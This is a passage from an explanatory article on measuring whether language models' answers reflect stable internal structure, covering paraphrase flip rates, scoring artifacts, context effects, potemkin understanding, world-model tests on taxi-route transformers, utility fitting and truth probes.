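where each $D$ is the rate at which two samples disagree. The difference is zero when every wording gives the same probability, however noisy the answers are. Because of the square, it is also small when the effect of wording is modest. Two wordings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 differ by only 0.04 on this measure, so a tester should look at the separate probabilities too.

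One sample per wording would not have distinguished the two questions. The model would always give nine "yes" answers and one "no" to question B, but it would give the same split on question A 39% of the time. Distinguishing them takes only three more samples under the wording that produced the "no", because the model would answer "no" all three times on question B but would do so on question A only once in a thousand attempts.

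*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation from random sampling and variation from wording separately. It uses ten random seeds with one wording, then 30 wordings at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token. If a model refuses so often that fewer than two valid answers remain, the paper treats the noise as undefined rather than zero, because a zero would make a model that declined to discuss its own experience look perfectly stable.

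Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the noise, but it doesn't show how close the model was to a different answer. A rewording that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the answer, while one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.55 has a much larger effect but leaves the answer unchanged. It is better to record the model's probabilities as well, where they are available.

### What average accuracy hides

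Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. They used deterministic decoding to exclude sampling noise. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, then checked the rest with a language-model judge and with a second model that tested whether the original and the paraphrase implied each other.

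Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within about five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, but results on individual questions changed much more. Faghih and colleagues report a mismatch rate, the share of questions where the result on the original wording differs from the most common result across all the wordings. The highest was 23.26%, for the smallest Qwen 3 model on MATH-500. Its accuracy by majority vote was 4.65 points below its accuracy on the original wording. If each answer was simply right or wrong, about 14% of the questions must have changed from right to wrong and about 9% from wrong to right, and the drop in accuracy is the difference between the two.

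In the most extreme case, Qwen 3 1.7B had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA by majority vote as on the original wording, yet its mismatch rate was 23.12%. Some of these mismatches may not be changes between right and wrong, because the factual benchmarks had a third label, "not attempted". On SimpleQA the same model had a mismatch rate of 21.83% but answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of its changes there must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which means the wording mostly affected whether the model guessed.

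Other ways of counting flips give very different figures for the same behaviour. Suppose the original version of question B is one of the nine that produce "yes". The mismatch rate counts no flip, because the majority also says "yes". A rule that counts any question with two different answers scores it as a full flip, and on this rule Faghih and colleagues found rates of up to 47.55%. Their measure of pairwise disagreement is

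$$1 - \sum_{l} P_l^2$$

where $P_l$ is the share of wordings that receive label $l$. For question B this gives $1 - 0.9^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.18$. It is slightly below the 20% in the invented example because the formula allows the same wording to come up twice. Any report of a flip rate should therefore give the rule and the number of wordings, since under the any-difference rule the figure can only stay the same or rise as a tester adds wordings.

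Faghih and colleagues also compare how often a model is right under *every* wording with how often it is right under *at least one*. They take the second figure as a sign of knowledge that the model has but doesn't retrieve reliably. This interpretation is reasonable for questions with thousands of possible answers, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but not for yes-or-no questions. A model that answered a yes-or-no question at random under ten wordings would be right at least once 99.9% of the time.

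Some of the measured instability came from bad paraphrases. Human checkers agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs, which leaves room for errors that matter when a model's mismatch rate is only 3%. The researchers repeated the analysis, requiring a second judge, GPT-5, to approve each paraphrase too. The mismatch rate fell from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.68% to 13.10% for Llama 3 8B. Faulty paraphrases may account for up to half of the apparent flips in a strong model and very few in a weak one. The problem would be worse with newer models if they flip less often.

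### When the scoring creates the flips

A flip can also come from the way a tester scores the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard scoring method takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. With this method, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether Gemma's written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. The ranking of four open models also became far more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

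Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artifact of evaluation. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy under rigid scoring, and anyone who measures flips by matching letters or exact words should take it seriously. It is weaker for individual answers. When people judged the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, only 73% of the questions were answered right every time or wrong every time. Rigid scoring can't explain the changes in the other 27%, because people judged those answers.

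The two papers' results are closer than their titles suggest. Both tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA. Hua and colleagues found that correctness varied for 12% of the questions, while Faghih and colleagues found at least two different labels for 18%, counting changes to "not attempted". On mathematics, Hua and colleagues found more variation in this model, 32% against Faghih and colleagues' 7.5%, but the 32% comes from a small sample in which they varied the templates, not the questions. A model can have nearly the same average score under every prompt and still change its answers to many questions.

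Replacing rigid scoring with a language-model judge introduces other errors. In the ProtectionBench study, two judges labelled every response by which action it chose first. They agreed on 99.3% of responses from models accessed through their developers' services, but on only 84.1% of those from Qwen 3.5 models. With a single judge, some labelling errors in the Qwen data could have been mistaken for flips. Li and colleagues sent disagreements to a third model and a few difficult cases to people.

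A judge model's labels also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined features of these instructions, such as the assigned role, sentence structure and length, and found that none consistently raised agreement between models scoring the same items. Since there is no reliable way to write a good judge prompt, a tester should at least use one fixed prompt for all framings and check a sample of the labels by hand, especially those that produced flips.

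### Changing the task around the question

People often see a model's answers inside something else it is writing, and that context can matter more than the wording of the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on six traits, ranging from "better vibes" to higher life expectancy. The models made each choice either on its own or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They could reason for up to 768 tokens in that context before picking A or B.

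For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers compared the effects of context, paraphrase and temperature. Two contexts produced significantly different choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 (10%) and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). With a significance threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce about three of the context results, one or two of the paraphrase results, and seven or eight of the temperature results, so there was little sign that paraphrasing or temperature had an effect.

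These percentages count detectable differences but don't measure their size. A second experiment gives some idea of the size. Trhlik and colleagues had the models choose between 50 outcomes, such as saving lives or receiving money, and fitted a score to each outcome in each context. The overall order was almost the same across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. The ratio between two outcomes' scores varied much more. For the median pair, the largest of the five ratios, one per context, was 2.47 times the smallest. Noise in the estimates would push that figure above 1 even if context had no effect, so it probably overstates the shift somewhat.

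Trhlik and colleagues report that earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues found preferences measured this way to be stable under translation into seven languages, changes of phrasing and capitalisation, and the addition of unrelated text. None of those changes altered the model's task. A model can therefore pass a demanding paraphrase test and still answer differently when it writes an essay, and the test result does little to predict whether it will.

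The bare question is also a context. Compared with its average across the five contexts, every model leaned more towards countries of the Global North when the question stood alone and more towards the Global South in a vlog script. A tester who only rewords the bare question sees only part of the range of answers and may mistake that part for the model's typical behaviour.

These shifts are less clear as evidence about internal structure. "Better vibes" has no correct answer, and a Reddit post may reasonably call for a different opinion from a school essay. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their predictions of what the reader wanted. Life expectancy is a fairer test because the facts are the same in every context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still made significantly different choices on it in 6 of 10 pairs of contexts, while Qwen3-30B did so in none.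 Across the models, the gap between North and South moved by an average of 0.4 rank positions on life expectancy and democracy, compared with 1.9 on the subjective traits.

A tester should therefore have the model settle the question about sound in a news article, a school essay and a vlog script, as well as in reply to the bare question. If its answer changed in one of these, that would be more worrying than a changed answer about vibes. Assigning the model a character or leading it through a long conversation can change its answers further and needs separate tests.

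### What agreement cannot show

A flip rate near zero across validated paraphrases, negations, formats, languages and contexts is stronger evidence of stable structure when a model without that structure would be less likely to achieve it. To use invented numbers, the silence of space is so familiar that a framing-dependent model might still answer consistently under ten wordings 90% of the time. If a model with stable structure always does so, ten agreeing answers multiply the odds in favour of stable structure by only $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$. For an obscure fact on which a framing-dependent model would answer consistently only 5% of the time, the factor is 20. Testers therefore learn more from questions that a framing-dependent model would probably answer inconsistently.

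A memorised response can also be very stable. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each. The replies fell mostly into two groups, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Across 100 such open-ended requests, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Paraphrased versions of a request also produced word-for-word overlaps. The request for a metaphor had no factual answer, so the consistency most likely came from phrases that training had made very probable.

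A stock reply to "vacuum of space" could be just as stable, because most paraphrases keep the word "vacuum" and an automatic filter for meaning would not reject them. A tester can avoid this by including some wordings that use neither "vacuum" nor "space", like the first example in the table. That doesn't help with the question about qualia. If any question about a model's inner life triggers a standard denial, every faithful paraphrase will too, and the denial will look stable until someone asks about its implications.

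## Asking for consequences instead of rewordings

Someone who knows that sound cannot travel through a vacuum can work out that a crew in orbit won't hear a fuel tank explode on a nearby spacecraft, unless gas or debris hits their own hull. A question about the explosion asks for a consequence of that fact and need not be worded like a direct question about sound in a vacuum, so a stock reply to "vacuum of space" helps little. A model with an internal variable for the physics could use that variable to answer both questions.

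It could, but it doesn't have to, because a variable can matter for one task and not for another. Consequence questions therefore show how far a structure reaches. (Researchers who train false facts into a model use similar questions to measure how deeply the model has absorbed them.)

A wrong answer about a consequence is harder to interpret than a flip under paraphrase, because an inference needs more than the fact it starts from. To answer the explosion question correctly, a model must also consider that there is no air between the two ships. A tester can check that step with a control, such as the same explosion in a hangar full of air, where the crew should hear a bang. A model that says they hear nothing in either case is probably reacting to the mention of spaceships.

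| Kind of item | Example | Reply that fits the fact | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a definition | Define "mechanical wave", then say which of light, radio and sound can reach Earth from the Sun | Light and radio | The model may know the fact but misclassify radio |
| Reverse a relation | A bell rings in a sealed jar and grows faint as a pump runs. What is the pump removing? | Air | This is a textbook demonstration, so the model may have memorised it |
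| Judge its own example | Name a place where a shout would not carry for lack of air. In a new conversation, ask whether a shout would carry there | No | The model may always name the Moon, for which it has another stock reply |
| Combine answers | Does sound need a medium? Is there one between two satellites? Could a microphone on one pick up an alarm on the other? | Yes, effectively no, no | In a single conversation, the earlier answers give away the last one |

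Asking for consequences is especially useful for the question about qualia, which has no known correct answer to check against. Suppose researchers must pause either the model or an awake mouse for an hour, and want to interrupt as little felt experience as possible. A model that says mice have qualia and it does not should recommend pausing itself. If it recommends pausing the mouse, its answers conflict.

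### Correct definitions, failed applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can apply the concepts they define. They observe that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define it and write it wrongly, so a teacher who hears the right definition can expect the right kind of poem. A language model's misunderstandings may not follow the same pattern.

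To make this precise, they define an interpretation $f$ of a concept as a rule that marks every relevant string, such as a definition or a poem, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if, for every interpretation $f$ that a person could hold,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

and no smaller set would do. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets everything in $S$ right but has the wrong interpretation. The term comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then acknowledges that it doesn't rhyme.

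The researchers used definitions as the keystone for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models had to define each concept, then classify examples of it, generate new ones and edit existing ones. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The first three columns of figures below give their error rates on concepts they had defined correctly, and the last two come from tests in which models judged their own work.

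| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Incoherence | Automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
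| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The classification figures look worse than they are because the researchers doubled the error rates. Guessing is right half the time on that task, so doubling makes 1 the score for guessing. An overall rate of 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. The researchers doubled the figures in the last two columns for the same reason, but not those for generating and editing.

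It is also unclear how people would have done. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post about the study, criticizes the lack of a human baseline, though the post's author doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Because the researchers selected these examples, the examples show that such mistakes occur but not how often.

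The missing baseline matters most for the psychological biases. The models had to label whether Reddit posts showed biases such as catastrophizing, and the answer key for each post was the majority view of three experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 0.62 on this task, yet it made no errors when it had to write examples of the same biases or edit posts to add or remove them. That pattern would be strange if the model had failed to grasp the concepts. The posts may instead have been hard to judge, and the experts' rate of disagreement would help to show how hard.

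The generation tasks had a different problem, because their prompts added constraints that even someone who understands the concept could fail to meet. In game theory, for example, a model might have to write a payoff matrix of a given size that shrinks to another given size once the players discard their inferior strategies. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game theory generation item but only 18% of the psychological ones. The study shows that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can apply a concept, but its failure rates reflect several causes.

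All of these models are now old. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested ten models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a different task, assessing the risk of bias in medical research. All ten scored lower on logical fidelity across a chain of judgements than on the single judgements. We should expect some drop in any score that requires several judgements to be right at once, since five independent judgements that are each right 90% of the time are all right only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

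Two of the paper's other findings don't depend on that arithmetic. When models found good evidence, they still often failed to reach the right label, 18.63% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22% to 28% for most of the others. When they lacked sufficient evidence, they still usually gave the right label, which suggests they relied on what they had learned in training. A benchmark that scored only the labels would count those answers as successes.

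### When a model judges its own examples

A tester does not need an answer key if the model judges its own work. Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, 2,880 in all. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's judgement contradicted what it had been asked to write. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64 according to the paper's text, although the lowest overall score in its table is 0.03.

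GPT-4o's score of 0.64 means that it contradicted itself on 32% of the examples. In each of those cases, either the example or the judgement was wrong, whatever the experts would have said, so this result is harder to dismiss than the classification rates.

A low score is less informative. DeepSeek-R1 never contradicted itself about psychological biases, but it disagreed with the experts on 41% of the Reddit posts (a scaled rate of 0.82). It may have a consistent concept of each bias that differs from the experts', or its own examples may have been so obvious that agreeing with itself was easy. A tester could distinguish these explanations by having the model judge another model's examples or by asking it for borderline cases.

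The automatic test extends the method to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After a model answered a question correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and write a second version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded both versions. The overall rate was 0.62, meaning that in about 31% of cases the grade did not match whether the answer was meant to be correct. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because each disagreement implies that the model made a mistake in either writing or grading, while some mistakes it makes in both go unnoticed.

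That argument is weaker for the deliberately wrong answers. If a model tries to insert an error but leaves the answer correct, and then grades it as correct, the test counts this as a potemkin, even though the model may have understood the concept. This could help explain why o3-mini scored 0.03 on incoherence and 0.66 on this test, though the questions also differed.

Mancoridis and colleagues place their work in a line of research on logical inconsistency that includes the *reversal curse*. Berglund and colleagues coined the term in 2023, when they reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model with this problem might name a singer's mother but fail to name the singer when asked who the mother's child is. It could use the fact in only one direction, and paraphrasing the original question would not reveal this.

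A tester should ask the forward and reverse questions in separate conversations. If "A is B" already appears in the prompt, the model can simply reverse that sentence, so a correct answer is weak evidence of what training stored in its weights. The original finding of this reversal problem is from 2023, so a tester should also measure it in a current model rather than assume it persists.

### Good directions and the map behind them

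With poems and biases, someone has to judge whether an application is correct, but a route can be checked exactly against a street map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW". The models never saw the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

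The models did very well by ordinary measures. One model learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. For new pairs of start and end points, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Its most likely next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a probe on its last layer identified the current intersection 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect Four to show that choosing legal moves is weaker evidence than it sounds. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move unless that column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, its choices are legal in more than 99% of positions.

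Their own tests look further ahead. Suppose two routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ end at the same intersection, with the same destination still to reach. The taxi is then in the same situation, however it got there. If $L(s)$ is the set of continuations that the model accepts after route $s$, a model with the right map should satisfy

$$L(s_1) = L(s_2)$$

A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The *compression* score resembles a paraphrase test in that it uses pairs of different histories that lead to the same situation. It is in effect the share of these pairs for which the test finds no difference in the continuations the model accepts. A *distinction* score covers pairs that lead to different situations, where some continuations should be possible after only one of the two histories.

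The shortest-path model had a compression score of 0.10 and detected only 20% of the continuations that should have distinguished one situation from another. A model trained on random walks through the city detected essentially all of them, but its compression score was only 0.50.

The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-path model's routes were valid. That fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 8% with a 10% chance. The random-walk model did much better, with 74% of its routes still valid when three quarters of the turns were random. The shortest-path model had learned little from its training about what to do off the shortest routes.

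Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could produce such a map, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's internal map was incoherent.

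Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they found a direction in the model's activations that identified the intersection with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to another intersection. In 200 test scenes, the model chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections.

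The model therefore had a good map and used it. Its errors came mostly from representing its current position on that map poorly. Late in a long ride, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. These errors are not randomly distributed, which may be why the artificially corrupted routes gave a better map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout, the share of generated rides with only legal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

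Their findings also weaken the compression score as a test of whether a model recognises the same situation twice. For all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, each leading to a shared intersection, they could read the correct intersection from the activations after both routes. This included the 94 pairs that failed the test. The model represented the taxi's location correctly when the routes met, and its errors came later in the route.

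The original conclusion is better supported for the shortest-path model. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of its intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and could recover the next intersection along a street in 23.5% of cases, compared with 89.2% for the random-walk model. The shortest-path model did have an internal compass pointing towards the destination, which, together with familiar routes, may be enough to give excellent directions until someone forces a detour.

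A failed consequence test can mean that a structure is missing or that the model uses it unreliably, and the two taxi models seem to be examples of each. The difference may not matter to a company that only wants to know whether its taxis will reach their destinations. It will matter to someone trying to fix the model, because a model with a good map needs help tracking its position, while one without a map needs different training data.

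Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in general-purpose language models that solved seating puzzles for three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. Nobody has shown whether GPT-4 lacked a representation of the seats or had one and lost track of it, and the taxi result is a reason not to assume that it lacked one.

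### Choices that fit on one scale

Answers about values can't be checked against an external reference such as a map, but some choices imply others. If a model chooses a museum over a parrot and a parrot over a bicycle, it should choose the museum over the bicycle. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* with 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes by replying only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

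They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assigns each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and treats each choice as a comparison of two random draws:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here $x \succ y$ means that the model chooses $x$ over $y$, $d$ is the gap between the two averages, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the draws. The function $\Phi$ converts $d/s$ into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose the museum, the parrot and the bicycle have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula then gives an 84% chance of choosing the museum over the parrot and the same chance of choosing the parrot over the bicycle. It also predicts a 98% chance of choosing the museum over the bicycle,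 which a tester can check by asking the model.

A good fit is hard to achieve for a large set of outcomes. With 500 outcomes, the formula has to account for 124,750 possible pairs using at most 1,000 numbers. Mazeika and colleagues report that choices become more decisive and better described by utilities as models get larger. They also counted cycles, in which a model chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. If every choice were an independent coin toss, 25% of triples would be cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns for three outcomes are cycles. In the largest models the figure was below 1%.

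They conclude from this that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" and are more than a parroting of biases in the training data. The evidence does count against haphazard parroting. But a model would also have very few cycles if it estimated how much a typical person would value each outcome and always chose the higher estimate, or if it copied the opinions of a single consistent author. The trend with scale could also have another explanation. More capable models read the descriptions more accurately, which would make their choices less noisy even if their values had not changed.

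### Why a good fit does not show stability

*Coherence* is whether answers to different questions fit together, while *stability* is whether the answer to one question stays the same across framings. A utility fit measures coherence, and it can be perfect in every framing even when the answers change completely between framings.

Suppose a tester asks a model to choose between pairs of the museum, the parrot and the bicycle in two formats. The model always ranks them in that order when it has to reply with a single letter, and in the reverse order when it has to write a paragraph before choosing. Neither format produces a cycle, and each format's answers fit their own set of utilities almost perfectly. Yet the answer to every pair changes with the format, so the flip rate is 100%.

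Pooling the two formats would hide the problem. Each outcome would win half of its comparisons, so the fit would give all three the same utility and the model would appear indifferent among them. Combining the results from both orders of each pair carries a similar risk. If a model always answers "A", the combined probability is 50% for every pair, the same as for a model with no preference. Combining the orders stops this habit from looking like a preference, but a tester who wants to measure stability should also report the results for each order separately.

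In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the broader case against trusting one format. They test three assumptions behind surveys that measure how closely a model's values match those of different cultures: that the match is a property of the model and not an artifact of the evaluation's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They conclude that survey methods have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks.

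They criticize surveys of culture, so their argument doesn't refute the finding that a model's choices in one format fit a utility scale. It applies to the further inference from that scale that the model has a general value system. Mazeika and colleagues can reply that their results held up under translation and rephrasing, and that Trhlik and colleagues found nearly the same order of outcomes across several writing tasks.

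That is good evidence that the order is fairly stable, and it makes a complete reversal like the one in the example look unlikely for most outcomes. The ratios between utility scores shifted much more across those tasks than the order did. A model may therefore prefer saving a life to receiving money in every framing, even though the amount of money it would trade for a life changes from one framing to another.

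A tester can check whether utilities hold across question formats by fitting them in one format and using them to predict answers in another. The formats might include a forced choice between letters, a rating for each outcome, a ranking of ten outcomes at once, and a choice that allows "no preference". The last is important because a forced choice makes a model pick a letter even if it has no preference. If predictions across formats are nearly as accurate as predictions within one, the utilities are a better candidate for stable structure. If they are much less accurate, the tester has found several coherent sets of choices and should not average them.

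### Holding steadily to a contradiction

Answers can also be stable without being coherent. A model might answer "no" to every paraphrase of "Do you have qualia?" and "yes" to every paraphrase of "Do you enjoy the felt warmth of the colour red?" The flip rate would be zero for both questions, and a tester would notice the contradiction only by comparing the two answers.

Something similar happens when a system prompt gives a model a deliberately contradictory self-description, for example one saying both that the model is a lasting pattern and that no such pattern exists. When offered other identities, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 still consistently rated the contradictory one in their system prompt highest. GPT-4o seldom mentioned the contradictions. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed them and was less attached to the description, but it sometimes defended it by calling the tensions productive or by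 setting the contradictory sentences aside.

These preferences stayed the same when the set of alternatives changed, but not when the system prompt changed. The model rated the same contradictory descriptions much lower when it had started with a different identity and they were among the alternatives. The consistent pattern was mostly a tendency to favour whatever description the prompt supplied.

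## Training a probe and finding out what it reads

A tester can look for a single internal variable behind a model's consistent answers by training a probe on the model's activations. Training the probe is routine, but finding out what it detects is much harder.

### From statements to a score

A tester starts with statements already known to be true or false. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used Azaria and Mitchell's collection of 6,084 short statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and general science. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is labeled 1 for true, and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" is labeled 0 for false. The labels have to be correct because the probe learns to predict them even when they don't match the facts.

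The tester runs each statement through the model and saves one activation, usually at the last token, because only that position has access to the whole sentence. The probe receives only this vector, not the text. In their later paper on belief, Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim they are considering.

The tester also has to choose a layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the distance between the true and false groups of activations with the spread within each group, and chose the layer where this ratio was highest. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, counting from 0. In Llama 2 7B, the ratio had a clear peak for only one topic, Spanish-to-English translation. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that probes are most accurate in the middle layers, and that linear probes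 did better than small neural networks.

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. It turns an activation $h$ into a probability that the statement is true:

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $w \cdot h$ is the weighted sum, and $b$ is a constant. Software chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

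where $y_i$ is the label of statement $i$ and $p_i$ is the probe's probability for it. The first part is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label, and the second keeps the weights small. The resulting $w$ is the *truth direction*, or at least a candidate for it.

A probe's accuracy on its training statements means little, because a probe with 4,096 weights and only a few hundred statements can usually fit any labels, including random ones. The tester therefore sets some statements aside, often 20%, and scores the probe on those. A random split is a fairly easy test, since "Tripoli is a city in Libya" may be in the training set and another sentence about Tripoli in the test set. Azaria and Mitchell instead trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30B and an additional set of statements about capitals, accuracy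 on the six original topics ranged from 69% to 88%. Those figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers kept the most accurate of ten probes each time.

AUROC measures how well the probe ranks true statements above false ones. Suppose three true statements get scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the true one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is $5/6 \approx 0.83$. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay at 1 even if a new framing pushes every score up so far that the probe classifies every statement as true. A tester should therefore report accuracy too.

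### Controls for a high score

A probe might score well only because of how it was tested. To check, a tester can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If the best of 32 layers reaches an AUROC of 0.6 with shuffled labels, a score of 0.6 with real labels is no evidence that the model's activations carry information about the labels.

In a different check, Bao and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to its activations. On held-out statements about animals, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. So the probes were detecting information that the model had gained in training, but this doesn't show that the information is about truth.

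Probes can also memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this in ELMo, a language model from 2018. They tested whether a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on finds grammar in the activations or just learns which words are usually nouns. Their *control task* randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their tags.

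A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores *selectivity*. The network learned the control's meaningless labels nearly as well as the real ones, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

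*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too unlike real language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same tag, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's tag. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how the tester builds the control, and it is more useful for comparing two probes than for measuring what a model represents.

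Researchers still use the idea, adapting it to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Someone testing a truth probe could likewise shuffle labels within each topic, in case most of the geography statements are true and most of the chemistry statements are false.

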